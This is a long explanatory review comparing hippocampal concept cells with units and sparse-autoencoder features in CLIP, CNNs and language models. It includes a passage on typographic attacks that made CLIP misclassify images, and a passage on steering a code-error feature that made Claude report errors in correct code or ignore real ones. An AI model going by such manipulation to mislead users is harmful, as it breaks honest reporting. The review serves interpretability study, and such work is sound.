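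The activity of these neurons also partly predicted the patients' answers. In *Concept cells and pronouns*, Dolan (2024) reports that patients were more likely to identify the right person when the neuron fired strongly at the pronoun. Some sentences were ambiguous, such as one in which Donald Trump and Shrek walk into a bar and "he" sits down. The Shrek neuron fired more at the name "Shrek" on trials where the patient later decided that "he" meant Shrek. This firing came before the decision but may not have influenced it, since paying more attention to Shrek would probably both strengthen the neuron's response and make the patient more likely to choose Shrek.

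### The story during sleep

When a rat runs along a path, its place cells fire in sequence, and they tend to repeat that sequence when it later rests or sleeps. Many neuroscientists think this replay helps make memories last. They link it to slow-wave sleep, the deepest stage, and to ripples, which are brief bursts of fast electrical waves in the hippocampus.

Niediek and colleagues kept recording overnight to look for something similar in people. For each pair of hippocampal neurons, they counted spikes in quarter-second intervals and measured how strongly the two counts were correlated.

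| Period after learning | Pairs of concept cells | Pairs of unresponsive neurons with similar firing rates |
|---|---|---|
| Awake | 0.039 | 0.006 |
| Slow-wave sleep | 0.039 | 0.018 |
| Ripples during slow-wave sleep | 0.182 | 0.040 |

The concept cells fired together more than the other neurons did, especially during ripples, although there were only 13 or 14 pairs of concept cells. The story may not be the reason, since concept cells might fire together more than other neurons on any night. This comparison can't rule that out, because the researchers put every picture that had clearly activated a neuron into the story and so had no concept cells for things outside it.

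A comparison with the period before learning could settle this, so the researchers examined a larger group of 114 pairs of selective neurons. Pairs that fired together more during recall also tended to do so during slow-wave sleep (correlation 0.20, p = 0.034). The corresponding correlation for the period before the experiment was slightly larger, at 0.22, but not significant (p = 0.11). Niediek and colleagues take the lack of significance as a sign that learning made the difference, but it is probably because only about half of the pairs had usable recordings from that period. Some of the neurons may therefore have been linked before the patients saw the story.

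The order of firing did not follow the story. In the hippocampus during slow-wave sleep, 28 pairs of neurons had a reliable firing order, and in 11 of them it matched the order of the two concepts in the story. The test could have missed a weak tendency, because significance required at least 20 matches, but 11 is fewer than the 14 expected by chance.

Niediek and colleagues attribute the difference from rats to when the cells get their meaning. Before a rat enters a new environment, its place cells aren't tied to locations there, so the hippocampus can assign cells that already fire in sequence to successive points along the path. The human neurons already responded to their concepts before the patients learned the story, so the hippocampus couldn't reassign them to fit an existing sequence. This would mean the brain stores the order of events in some other way. The tasks also differ, since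 a rat moves continuously through overlapping places, while the patients learned a list of separate things.

The story experiment is also relevant to the 41% of units that seemed to learn a new association. If learning spreads responses that widely, many neurons should have begun to respond to neighbouring concepts in the story. Only 25 of the 339 responsive units (7%) responded to more than one picture, and some of those may have done so before learning. The criterion made weak second responses harder to detect, but the result still suggests that lasting overlap is closer to a few percent than to 41%.

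### How does a concept get its cells?

Ison and colleagues found almost no sign that learning recruits previously unresponsive neurons. Of 562 units that responded to none of the pictures beforehand, only three came to respond to a pair more than to the other pictures. New associations mostly appeared in neurons that already responded to one of the two things. But the patients probably already knew most of these people and landmarks, so the experiment can't show where the neurons for an entirely new concept come from.

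Responses to researchers whom patients had met only a day or two earlier suggest that neurons come to encode a new person quickly. Research on mice offers a possible mechanism. According to the 2024 review *Memory engram stability and flexibility*, the neurons that encode an experience are those that were easily excited when it happened. They stay excitable for a few hours, so a second experience on the same day recruits some of them too. If this also happens in people, the groups of neurons encoding two strangers met at the same party would overlap from the start.

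A 2026 conference poster, *The Emergence of Concept Cells in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, describes an attempt to observe concept cells as they form. Over several days, patients learn to sort cartoon monsters into two families, and the researchers test them on new monsters. Preliminary results suggest that neurons selective for one family appear early in learning. But monsters in a family share features, so these neurons could be responding to the features. Testing whether the neurons also respond to the family's name would help to rule this out.

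### Would a memory fail without them?

These experiments show that concept cells fire when people see, recall or think about something, but not that a memory depends on the firing. Mackay and colleagues, for instance, found that concept cells fired more while patients learned a picture's location if the patients later remembered that location. Attention could explain this, because a patient who concentrates on a picture may both fire these neurons more strongly and remember the location better.

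Familiarity is a less serious concern because it can't easily explain why firing rises for a paired picture but not for others shown equally often.

Brain damage provides some causal evidence. Patients like H.M. keep much of their older knowledge after MTL damage, so concept cells there can't be essential for knowing who a familiar person is, though they may be essential for remembering a new meeting with that person. But the damage destroys every kind of neuron in the area, so it can't show which kinds matter.

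Experiments in animals can be much more precise. The 2023 review *Engram neurons* describes experiments in which silencing or destroying neurons assigned to one memory stopped animals from retrieving it but not from learning new things. Other experiments tested the role of neurons shared between memories. Mice learned to avoid a taste and to fear a cue, and the two memories became linked when the mice recalled them together. The shared neurons were necessary for the link but not for either memory. *The Quest for the Hippocampal Memory Engram* (2021) likewise reports that silencing shared neurons stopped one memory from triggering another while leaving both intact. The overlap theory predicts these results, although nobody has shown that these mouse neurons represent concepts as the human ones do.

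No study has silenced the neurons for a single concept in a person. Animal experiments that silence selected neurons typically rely on genetic changes to those neurons, which researchers can't make in human patients. Surgeons can pass current through an electrode, but this affects many neurons at once. De Falco and colleagues found that neurons recorded on the same wire don't tend to respond to related things, so a pulse aimed at a neuron that responds to Jackie Chan would also disturb neurons for unrelated concepts.

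Until more precise methods exist, researchers could study forgetting. Ison and colleagues' patients learned 98% of their pairs, and the patients in the sleep study recalled 94% of their stories the next morning, so neither experiment had many failures to examine. With more pairs and a longer delay, patients would forget some. If associations depend on shared neurons, the forgotten pairs should be the ones whose neurons have gone back to responding to only one of the two pictures.

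## Do artificial networks have single units like concept cells?

An artificial neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. A typical unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, as a linear decoder does, and adds a constant, *b*. It outputs the total if it is positive and zero if it isn't:

activation = max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the network's errors on many examples. Nobody chooses in advance what the units in the middle layers respond to, so researchers have to find out, as they do with neurons.

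The simplest way to find out what a unit responds to is to run a large collection of images through the network and look at the ones that activate the unit most. Researchers can also synthesise an image by repeatedly adjusting its pixels to raise the unit's activation. To learn what the unit contributes, they can ablate it, usually by fixing its activation at zero, and see which of the network's answers get worse. They can do this for every unit, with a million images if necessary, whereas in studies of concept cells a patient sees about 100 pictures and researchers cannot switch off a cell.

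### Spider-Man and Halle Berry

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) explicitly compared units in CLIP, an OpenAI model, with concept cells. CLIP has one part for images and another for text, and OpenAI trained it to match images from the internet with their captions. Goh and colleagues examined a late layer of the image part. This layer has about 2,560 units in the version of CLIP they studied most.

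One unit in an artificial network responded to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, comic-book drawings of him and images of the word "spider". The Halle Berry neuron had likewise responded to photographs, drawings and her written name. A face unit in an older image-recognition network responded to photographs of faces but not to drawings or text.

The match isn't exact, because the CLIP unit also fires for real spiders and for other characters from the Spider-Man films and comics. It seems to represent a theme more than a person. Goh and colleagues worry that the term "concept neurons" would encourage people to read too much into such units. They compare the units to topics instead. They found no unit for Jennifer Aniston, but they found one for *Friends* that fires for her.

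"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" examines a Donald Trump unit in the model CLIP in more detail. The researchers collected about 650 images that activated the unit to different degrees, then labelled them without seeing the activations. Of the images that activated it by more than 30 standard deviations, over 90% were related to Trump. Strong activation therefore usually indicates a link to Trump, but this test doesn't show how often pictures of Trump activate the unit strongly. To check this, the researchers searched the web for photographs of 11 public figures giving speeches. Photographs of Trump activated the unit most, and those of close associates such as Mike Pence activated it more weakly. The unit's response is therefore graded by association, much as the responses of many MTL neurons seem to be.

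CLIP has units like this for only a few people, and represents most of the people it can recognise through combinations of units. Trump was the only person for whom the researchers found a unit in every version of the model. According to OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, CLIP could also often identify photographs taken in San Francisco, although the researchers found no San Francisco unit.

In a sample of 50 units, Goh and colleagues judged 76% to be interpretable and 18% to be polysemantic, meaning that they responded to several unrelated things. They could not interpret the other 6%. One polysemantic unit responded to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. A common explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units.

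*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) compares an artificial neuron that responds to both Philadelphia and Philip with the Jennifer Aniston neuron, which also responded to Lisa Kudrow. But the two actresses are closely associated, while Philadelphia and Philip share little more than some letters. Concept cells that respond to several things usually respond to related ones, so they are weak evidence that the brain uses polysemantic neurons that respond to unrelated things.

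### Fooling CLIP with a label

Many of CLIP's units respond to written words as well as to objects, so Goh and colleagues tried to change its classifications by adding text to pictures, which they called a typographic attack. When they wrote "iPod" eight times across a photograph of a meerkat, CLIP classified it as an iPod with 95.5% confidence. In tests on 1,000 photographs, adding the word "trash" led CLIP to classify the image as a waste container 95.4% of the time, and adding dollar signs led it to classify the image as a piggy bank 36.4% of the time. Handwritten labels on real objects also changed its classifications.

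The researchers got the idea for the piggy-bank attack from a unit that responded to both piggy banks and dollar signs. But they found other attacks by trying short class names, so a successful attack doesn't prove that any particular unit caused the error. They had more direct evidence that units that respond to emotions affect CLIP's output. When they raised the activation of such a unit for a blank image, CLIP matched the image more strongly with the corresponding emotion word.

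Conflicting words also affect people, who are slower and less accurate at naming the colour of a printed word when the word names a different colour (the Stroop effect). CLIP can't spend longer on a difficult picture, and it made a great many errors on this task. A person who sees a dog labelled "pizza" still knows that it's a dog, even if the label brings pizza to mind. Concept cells can respond to a name without making the patient mistake the name for the thing, because other parts of the brain have already done most of the recognition.

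### How selective is a selective unit?

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, showed that the answer depends heavily on how researchers measure selectivity. They ran about 1.3 million photographs through AlexNet, an early image classifier with 1,000 classes, and analysed the 721,536 it classified correctly.

One unit looked like a detector for Monarch butterflies. Of the 60 photographs that activated it most, 59 showed Monarchs, a precision of 98%, which is above the 75% that earlier researchers had required to call a unit an object detector. But the collection contained 1,241 photographs of Monarchs, so 95% of them were not in the top 60, and 72 didn't activate the unit at all.

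A lower cutoff includes more photographs of Monarchs but also more photographs of other things. To find the best compromise, Gale and colleagues used informedness, which is the hit rate minus the false positive rate. The unit's highest informedness was 0.82, but they report that over 99% of the photographs above the cutoff that gave this score showed something other than a Monarch. They concluded that AlexNet's hidden layers, those between input and output, contain no object detectors.

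That 99% overstates the problem because Monarchs are so rare in the collection. A unit that exceeded the cutoff for 91% of Monarchs and 9% of other photographs would also have an informedness of 0.82. It would produce about 1,130 hits and 65,000 false alarms, so 98% of the photographs above the cutoff would show something else.

Nobody has tested a concept cell this severely. A neuron that responded to every picture of Aniston and to one in 1,000 other pictures would usually look perfect in a session with 87 pictures. With the same numbers of photographs as in the butterfly test, it would produce 1,241 hits and about 720 false alarms. The butterfly unit did far worse than that, but its informedness of 0.82 corresponds to an area under the ROC curve of roughly 0.91. The units that passed the invariance test in 2005 had a median area of 0.94, so by that standard the butterfly unit might well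 have counted as invariant too.

Gale and colleagues also showed volunteers synthesised images for units in two hidden layers. Fewer than 5% of the units had images in which at least 80% of the volunteers saw a familiar object. This is far below the 76% for CLIP, but the volunteers had to name a concrete object from synthesised images alone, whereas Goh and colleagues also looked at real images and words, and accepted themes such as a colour or an emotion.

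### Removing selective units

If selective units matter, removing them should do more damage than removing others. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this in three image-recognition networks. They compared a unit's average activation for its preferred class with its average for all other classes:

selectivity = (preferred − others) / (preferred + others)

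The index is 0 if every class activates the unit equally and 1 if only one class activates it. Gale and colleagues object that the averages can hide many false alarms. A unit whose average activation is 19 for Monarchs and 1 for other photographs scores 0.9, even if one in 19 of the other photographs activates it as strongly as a Monarch does.

Morcos and colleagues set units to zero one at a time and measured how much the network's error increased. In a network that recognised handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity hardly predicted how much damage its removal did (correlation 0.095). In one that sorted small photographs into ten classes, removing more selective units tended to do less damage (correlation −0.428), although nearly all of this effect came from the early layers. In the largest network, removing selective units was no more harmful than removing others. The researchers suggested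 that highly selective units might even be bad for a network.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that overall accuracy is the wrong measure. They removed a unit that responded to beds from a network that recognised 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Averaged over all 365 classes, those two losses come to 0.1 points, so both papers can be right. A unit's selectivity poorly predicted how much its removal reduced overall accuracy, but it predicted the loss for the worst-affected class well.

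Looking only at the worst-affected class exaggerates the damage somewhat, because some class will always do worst by chance. But chance can't explain why the affected classes matched what the unit responded to. For instance, removing a unit that responded to waterfalls cut accuracy for waterfalls by 50 points.

Ablation also can't show whether a network needed to develop selective units. If several units carry the same information, removing one may have little effect even though the information is essential. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, avoided this problem by rewarding or penalising selectivity during training. Penalising it raised one network's accuracy by more than two percentage points. In another, they could reduce average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without lowering accuracy, and almost to zero while losing only about two percentage points. Rewarding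 selectivity made every network perform worse.

These networks can therefore work with very little class selectivity, but a unit can be selective for something other than a class. For example, the bed unit helped the network recognise several kinds of place, even though "bed" was not one of the network's classes. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that their results might not apply to such units.

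### Holding several words at once

*Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (Bowers et al., 2014) proposes that networks develop selective units because these units avoid the ambiguity that arises when several distributed patterns are active at once. Researchers call this ambiguity the superposition catastrophe.

In a recurrent network, a layer's output feeds back into it and so can preserve earlier inputs. When trained to hold several words at once, one such network developed units that each responded to just one letter or word. It did not develop these units when trained on one item at a time.

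This seemed to conflict with a common view that distributed codes are needed to handle new items. Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015), in *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information*, therefore tested whether a similar network could recall words it had not been trained on. They built 1,000 possible words from ten opening consonants, ten vowels and ten endings, and trained a network with 200 hidden units to repeat lists of up to nine words in order. After training on 30 words, the network failed almost completely on new ones. After training on 300, it recalled new words very well and had developed selective units.

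Networks that have to hold several things at once don't always learn selective units. Bowers and colleagues note that an earlier recurrent network, by Matthew Botvinick and David Plaut, recalled lists of familiar letters with a distributed code. Bowers's network received each sound through a separate input unit, which may have made selective hidden units easier to learn. It also had only 200 hidden units, so the result may not hold for larger networks.

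Bowers and colleagues offer this as an explanation for selective neurons in the cortex. For the hippocampus, they cite David Marr's 1971 proposal that memories with little overlap allow fast learning, because storing a new memory changes few of the connections that hold old ones. Their simulations therefore make it more plausible that selective neurons can be useful, but don't directly explain concept cells in the hippocampus.

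### Single units in current models

Later work has found units that respond to both images and text in models that can also generate text. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes units that respond mainly to images, units that respond mainly to text, and units that respond to both, usually to the same concept in each.

Similar units respond to the same concept in sound and text. *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) reports that, in ten of twelve cases, switching off enough of these units to damage the task used to select them did not yet damage any unrelated task. Descriptions with synonyms, such as "furious" for "angry", picked out largely the same units.

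The closest test of the grandmother-cell idea in language models is *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026), which looked for "entity cells" in seven models using 200 well-known people, places and other entities. For each entity, the researchers wrote prompts such as "The origin of Barack Obama" and picked the unit whose activation at the end of the name was strongest and most consistent across prompts. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of these units were in the first six of 28 layers.

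This search always finds a top unit, even if the unit isn't selective, because it compares activation on a name with activation on unrelated text rather than on other names. The evidence for selectivity comes from changing the unit's activation. When the researchers multiplied the Obama unit's activation by −3, the model's score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while its score for Trump hardly changed. Of the 200 units, 131 passed a test of this kind. But reversing a unit's activation is more drastic than setting it to zero, so this doesn't show that the model would lose its ability to recall facts about Obama if the unit were inactive.

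Yona and colleagues also tested whether a single unit could make the model recall facts about an entity. They replaced the entity's name in a question with "X", set X's activity to the average across all the entities, and then increased the activity of one unit. The right answer was among the model's top five predictions for 63% of the questions when they used the entity's own unit, and for 2% when they used another entity's unit. But they chose the size of the increase that worked best for each entity, which makes the method look more reliable than it is.

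Obama's name usually had the same top unit when it was misspelled, and Paris usually had the same top unit in several scripts. But some units may respond partly to the last word of a name. Madrid shares its top unit with the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy shares one with Helen of Troy. The last word can't be the whole explanation, because Mexico and New Mexico have different top units.

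The results were much weaker in the Llama and Mistral model families, where only 40 of the 200 units passed the suppression test and only five of those could restore the right facts. So the Qwen2.5 result shows that a language model can have units like this, but not that most models do.

Many functions depend on groups of units instead. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 100 units were enough to control whether a model's verbs agreed with their subjects. When a question required the model to go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, small sets of units represented the intermediate steps. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites similar evidence from a newer model, Qwen3.6, where short descriptions of units could predict what would activate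 them strongly.

Units that researchers select for one function may also serve another. In *GKnow* (2026), removing 10 or 50 units to reduce gender stereotypes also damaged the models' factual knowledge about gender, such as which words refer to women.

### How close is the parallel?

The table compares concept cells with CLIP's units for people and characters and with the entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B.

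| Criterion | Concept cells | CLIP units | Entity cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selectivity | Few of about 100 pictures, often related ones | Strongest for one person or theme, weaker for associated ones | Suppression mostly affects one entity in 131 of 200 cases |
| Invariance | Varied photographs, sometimes drawings | Photographs, drawings and symbols | Many misspellings, aliases and scripts |
| Response to names | Written and spoken, in a minority of responsive units | Images of written words | Text is the only input |
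| Effect of removal | Unknown | Not reported for these units | Strong when researchers reverse the activation |
| Source of the association | The person's experience | Images with captions | Text |

Among artificial units, CLIP's are the most like concept cells in their invariance and response to names, but CLIP's training directly favors linking a face with a name. Photographs of Spider-Man and images of his name probably have similar captions, so the image encoder matches images to captions better if it represents both similarly. Patients also hear and read names alongside faces, but nobody trains them millions of times to match the two.

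The share of units that respond to a concept is harder to compare, because Goh and colleagues named units after what activated them most and did not count every unit that responded to Spider-Man. One Spider-Man unit out of 2,560 is 0.04% of the layer, below the 0.2% to 1% of MTL neurons that Waydo and colleagues estimated respond to each concept. If CLIP's sparseness were in the same range, 5 to 26 units in the layer would respond to Spider-Man.

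At the same sparseness, a concept represented by a few units in CLIP would be represented by millions of neurons in the MTL, so losing one neuron should make almost no difference to a person. But removing one unit from an artificial network can noticeably worsen its performance on a class, as it did for bedrooms and waterfalls. In this respect, some artificial units are closer than concept cells to the strict idea of a grandmother cell.

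The largest difference is how quickly associations form. MTL neurons can start responding to a new person within a day or two and can encode a new association within minutes. CLIP's weights stay fixed after training. Its Spider-Man unit can respond to a new drawing of Spider-Man, but processing a picture of Spider-Man with a stranger won't make the unit respond to later pictures of the stranger alone.

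## Are sparse features in language models a closer parallel?

In language models, many units respond to several unrelated things, so the closest match for a concept cell may not be a single unit. Many researchers now look instead for features, which they usually take to be directions in a layer's activity. A direction is a fixed mixture of activity across units, such as two parts of one unit to one part of another. These directions can overlap, which allows a layer to represent more features than it has units. This is called superposition.

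### Three features in two units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer units and then recover the list. Their model has two steps:

*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Here *x* lists how strongly each feature is present, *h* is the activity of the units, and *x*′ is the network's reconstruction of *x*. Each column of *W* is one feature's direction. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and *b* is a list of constants, all zero in the example below.

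Two units can represent three features as directions 120 degrees apart on a graph with one unit's activity on each axis: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Elhage and colleagues note that this arrangement is the best one for three equally important and equally rare features. A feature at full strength adds 1 to its own readout and subtracts 0.5 from each of the other two, because the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5.

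| Active features | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Readouts before ReLU | Recovered A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the network recovers it exactly, because ReLU removes the negative interference. When two are active, it recovers both at half strength, and when all three are active, they cancel out. Both units are polysemantic, because unit 1's activity rises for A and falls for B and C, while unit 2's rises for B and falls for C.

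Superposition is worthwhile only if features rarely occur together. Suppose each feature is active 1% of the time, independently of the others. If the network gave A and B a unit each and always guessed C's average, its squared error would average about 0.01, compared with 0.00015 for the triangle. But if each feature were active half the time, the triangle's error would be 0.56, while the error with separate units would be 0.25.

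Elhage and colleagues found this pattern in the networks they trained. When features were usually active, the networks represented only the most important ones. As features became rarer, the networks represented more of them in superposition. The researchers caution that it is unclear how far these results apply to real networks. But any particular person appears in very few texts or pictures, so superposition may explain why CLIP has dedicated units for only a few people.

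### Finding the directions

In a real network, researchers don't know the features or their directions in advance. To find them, they often train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activity *h* as a sum of a few features from a long list, or dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used this form:

*f*ᵢ = ReLU(*w*ᵢ · *h* + *a*ᵢ)

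*ĥ* = *c* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

loss = |*h* − *ĥ*|² + *λ*(*f*₁|*d*₁| + *f*₂|*d*₂| + …)

The top line gives the activity of feature *i*. The middle line adds up the feature directions *d*, each multiplied by its activity, to give the reconstruction *ĥ*. Training adjusts the weights *w*, the directions *d* and the constants *a* and *c* to minimize the loss, which grows with the reconstruction error and the total activity of the features. A larger *λ* makes the autoencoder use fewer features but reconstruct the layer less accurately.

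The penalty on activity makes the autoencoder underestimate the strength of features. If one feature has a true strength of 1 and a direction of length 1, the loss for an estimated strength *f* is (1 − *f*)² + *λf*, which is smallest at *f* = 1 − *λ*/2. With *λ* = 0.2, the estimate is only 0.9. Another common design, the Top-K autoencoder, avoids this problem because it has no penalty. It keeps only the *k* most active features, where the researcher chooses *k*, and sets the rest to zero.

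*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) traces sparse autoencoders back to neuroscience, to a model of the visual cortex that Bruno Olshausen and David Field published in 1996. The model represented small patches of natural photographs as sums of learned patterns, with a penalty that kept most patterns inactive. The learned patterns looked like short edges at different positions and angles, much like the stimuli that neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to.

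In Olshausen and Field's model, each pattern's activity represented the firing of a neuron. A sparse autoencoder's features are units in the autoencoder, not in the network researchers are trying to understand. The older model also searched for the best combination of patterns for each image, whereas an autoencoder calculates its features in one step. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) preferred the simpler calculation partly because a powerful search might find features that the original network couldn't access.

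### From Arabic script to the Golden Gate Bridge

Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied a small language model with one layer of 512 units. One unit responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers trained an autoencoder with 4,096 features on 8 billion samples of the layer's activity.

One of its features responded to Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text were in Arabic script, but they made up 81% of the tokens that activated the feature and 98% of those that activated it strongly. The researchers would have missed this feature if they had looked only at single units. When they checked the 20 texts that activated each unit most, only one unit had any Arabic, in one of its 20 texts.

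When the researchers removed the Arabic feature's contribution, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. When they fixed a feature's activity at a high value, the model produced text that matched the feature. A second model, trained from a different random starting point, had an Arabic feature whose activity correlated 0.91 with the original's. An autoencoder trained on a model with shuffled weights produced mostly features for single tokens and features the researchers couldn't interpret. The Arabic feature therefore seems to be part of what the model learned, not just a pattern in the text.

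An autoencoder's list of features can't show how many concepts a model has, because the number of features for one concept can depend on the autoencoder's size. With 512 features, the autoencoder had one for base64, a way to write computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096, it had three: one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits and one for data that encoded readable text. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting.

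In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models. They trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. The largest had a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. It was the most active feature for the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although they had trained the autoencoder only on activity produced by text. They also reported features for San Francisco, lithium and the chemist Rosalind Franklin that responded to images and to several languages.

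When the researchers set the bridge feature to ten times its highest natural activity, Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This intervention, called steering, also worked for a feature that responded to errors in computer code. That feature was active for a misspelled variable in three programming languages but not for the same misspelling in ordinary English. Raising its activity made Claude report an error in correct code, and pushing it far below zero made Claude ignore a real error.

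The Golden Gate Bridge feature resembles the hippocampal multi-unit that responded to pictures of the Sydney Opera House and to its name. But the feature's name describes only its strongest responses. It responds more weakly to other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that most of the time when the feature is active, the text isn't about the bridge.

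Templeton and colleagues argue that strong activations matter most because they affect the model's behaviour most. That is a reasonable defence of naming a feature after the Golden Gate Bridge, but it doesn't mean the feature activates only for the bridge. Neuroscientists face the same problem when they name a neuron after the picture it responded to most strongly.

The autoencoders also left out a lot of the layer's activity. The researchers report only that the features accounted for at least 65% of its variance. In the largest autoencoder, about 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

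### How well do the features hold up?

By 2025, many researchers had moved from collecting good examples to measuring how well sparse autoencoders work in general. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, listed the 80 most active units for each of four parts of speech in Google's Gemma-2-2B. About 38% of the units on at least one list were on all four. For a sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features, the figure was 18%.

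They also scored how well each unit's or feature's activity distinguished the categories, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). For parts of speech, the average rose from 0.34 for the model's units to 0.54 for the features. This probably overstates the improvement, because a feature scores 1 if all its activity comes from one category, even if it is rarely active. Still, both measures suggest that features are less polysemantic than units, although far from perfectly selective.

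### One feature for Tuesday?

A list of separate features may be a poor description of concepts that vary continuously. Bhalla and colleagues gave the language model Llama 3.1 sentences that varied in one respect, such as the day of the week, the year, the temperature or a colour. The model's activity for the seven days formed a loop. When the researchers moved the activity gradually from Wednesday's position to Thursday's, the model's answers also changed gradually, so the model seems to use this arrangement.

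Two coordinates are enough to locate a point on a flat loop, so an autoencoder could represent all the days with a small group of features. Five types of autoencoder instead spread each curve over many overlapping features. Different features responded most strongly to different days. Among the features for calendar years, some responded to years ending in the same digit, while others indicated the decade.

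In a test with 48 simulated shapes, autoencoders represented the shapes most compactly when about four features could be active at once. The autoencoders for Llama had between 64 and 256 active. They explained more than 85% of the variance in the model's activity, but needed far more features for each curve than the curve has dimensions. Bhalla and colleagues call this "dilution". They suggest it could explain why autoencoders trained on the same model often find different features, and why steering a single feature often works poorly. For example, changing only the Tuesday feature may push the activity off the loop to a place that doesn't correspond to any day.

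A feature that responds most to Tuesday and less to Monday and Wednesday closely resembles the concept cells with semantic tuning curves that Karkowski and colleagues describe. But the autoencoder may have created this narrow response by dividing a smooth loop into pieces. A concept cell's tuning curve can't be an artefact of this kind, because it comes from the firing of a neuron.

### Birds, chickens and absorption

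People organise many concepts into hierarchies. For example, a chicken is a bird, and a bird is an animal. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) looked for such hierarchies in six types of autoencoder trained on image models, including CLIP. For most types, they linked a general feature to a more specific one if the general feature was usually active when the specific one was.

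Most of the hierarchies had only two levels. For CLIP, only 80 of the roughly 2,120 features (4%) in the hierarchy from a standard Top-K autoencoder were at a depth of three or more. The best design had about 1,150 of 3,340 (34%) at that depth. One design forced features into a hierarchy, but its lower-level features were almost never more specific than the general features above them.

Some of the groupings would make sense to a person. In one, a general bird feature led to a chicken feature, which led to features for roosters, hens and eggs. Angels also appeared among the birds, probably because of their wings. Another general feature covered both swimming pools and billiards, which share the word "pool". CLIP learned from captions, so a shared word can group pictures that look nothing alike.

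A common failure is feature absorption, in which a general feature stays inactive where a more specific one has taken over its role. The loss function's penalty on feature activity helps explain why. Suppose the activity for a chicken is the sum of a bird direction and a chicken direction, both of length 1 and at right angles. The penalty is 2*λ* if the autoencoder uses two features, but only √2*λ*, or about 1.4*λ*, if it uses a single feature that points along the sum. Training therefore favors building "bird" into the chicken feature and keeping the bird feature inactive for chickens.

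Grandien and colleagues also found a milder form of absorption, in which the general feature stays active but weakens as the specific one strengthens. Some newer designs reduced complete absorption but not this milder form. A researcher who searched the features for "bird" might therefore wrongly conclude that the model doesn't treat chickens as birds.

### Features for both pictures and words

Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, looked for features that respond to both images and text in LLaVA-NeXT, a model that answers questions about images. They examined the first 5,000 of 131,072 features. For each feature, another model described what was common to the five images that activated the feature most strongly, then did the same for the five texts. They called a feature multimodal if the two descriptions were similar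 enough.

They found 132 multimodal features, 470 visual ones and 2,291 textual ones. The multimodal count depends heavily on how similar the descriptions have to be. On a scale where 1 means identical, a threshold of 0.7 gives 223 features, 0.8 gives 132 and 0.9 gives 23.

Multimodal features were a small minority, just as only a minority of selective MTL neurons respond to names. But the tests differ too much to compare the percentages. Every text in this experiment came with an image, so a feature could have responded to a word because of the picture that preceded it. The describing model also had access to both the images and the text when it described either one, which may have made its descriptions more alike. A test closer to the Halle Berry experiment would select features by their responses to pictures, then present the name without a picture.

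### A direction is not a neuron

The best features are closer to concept cells in what they respond to than most single units are. But a concept cell is one neuron, while the bridge feature is what Anthropic calls a "specific combination of neurons". In the two-unit example, features A, B and C each have a clear meaning, although neither unit does. If the brain worked like this, researchers recording from single neurons would never find an Aniston cell. They do find such cells, which is evidence that at least part of the MTL's code can be read from single neurons.

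Features and MTL neurons may also respond differently within a space of stimuli. A feature becomes more active the farther the layer's activity extends in its direction. Cao and colleagues found this steady increase in visual areas but hardly ever in MTL neurons, which tended to respond within a limited region of the space. This difference may be smaller in practice. If all of a layer's activity patterns had the same length, they would lie on a sphere, and the feature would be active only within a round patch of the sphere's surface.

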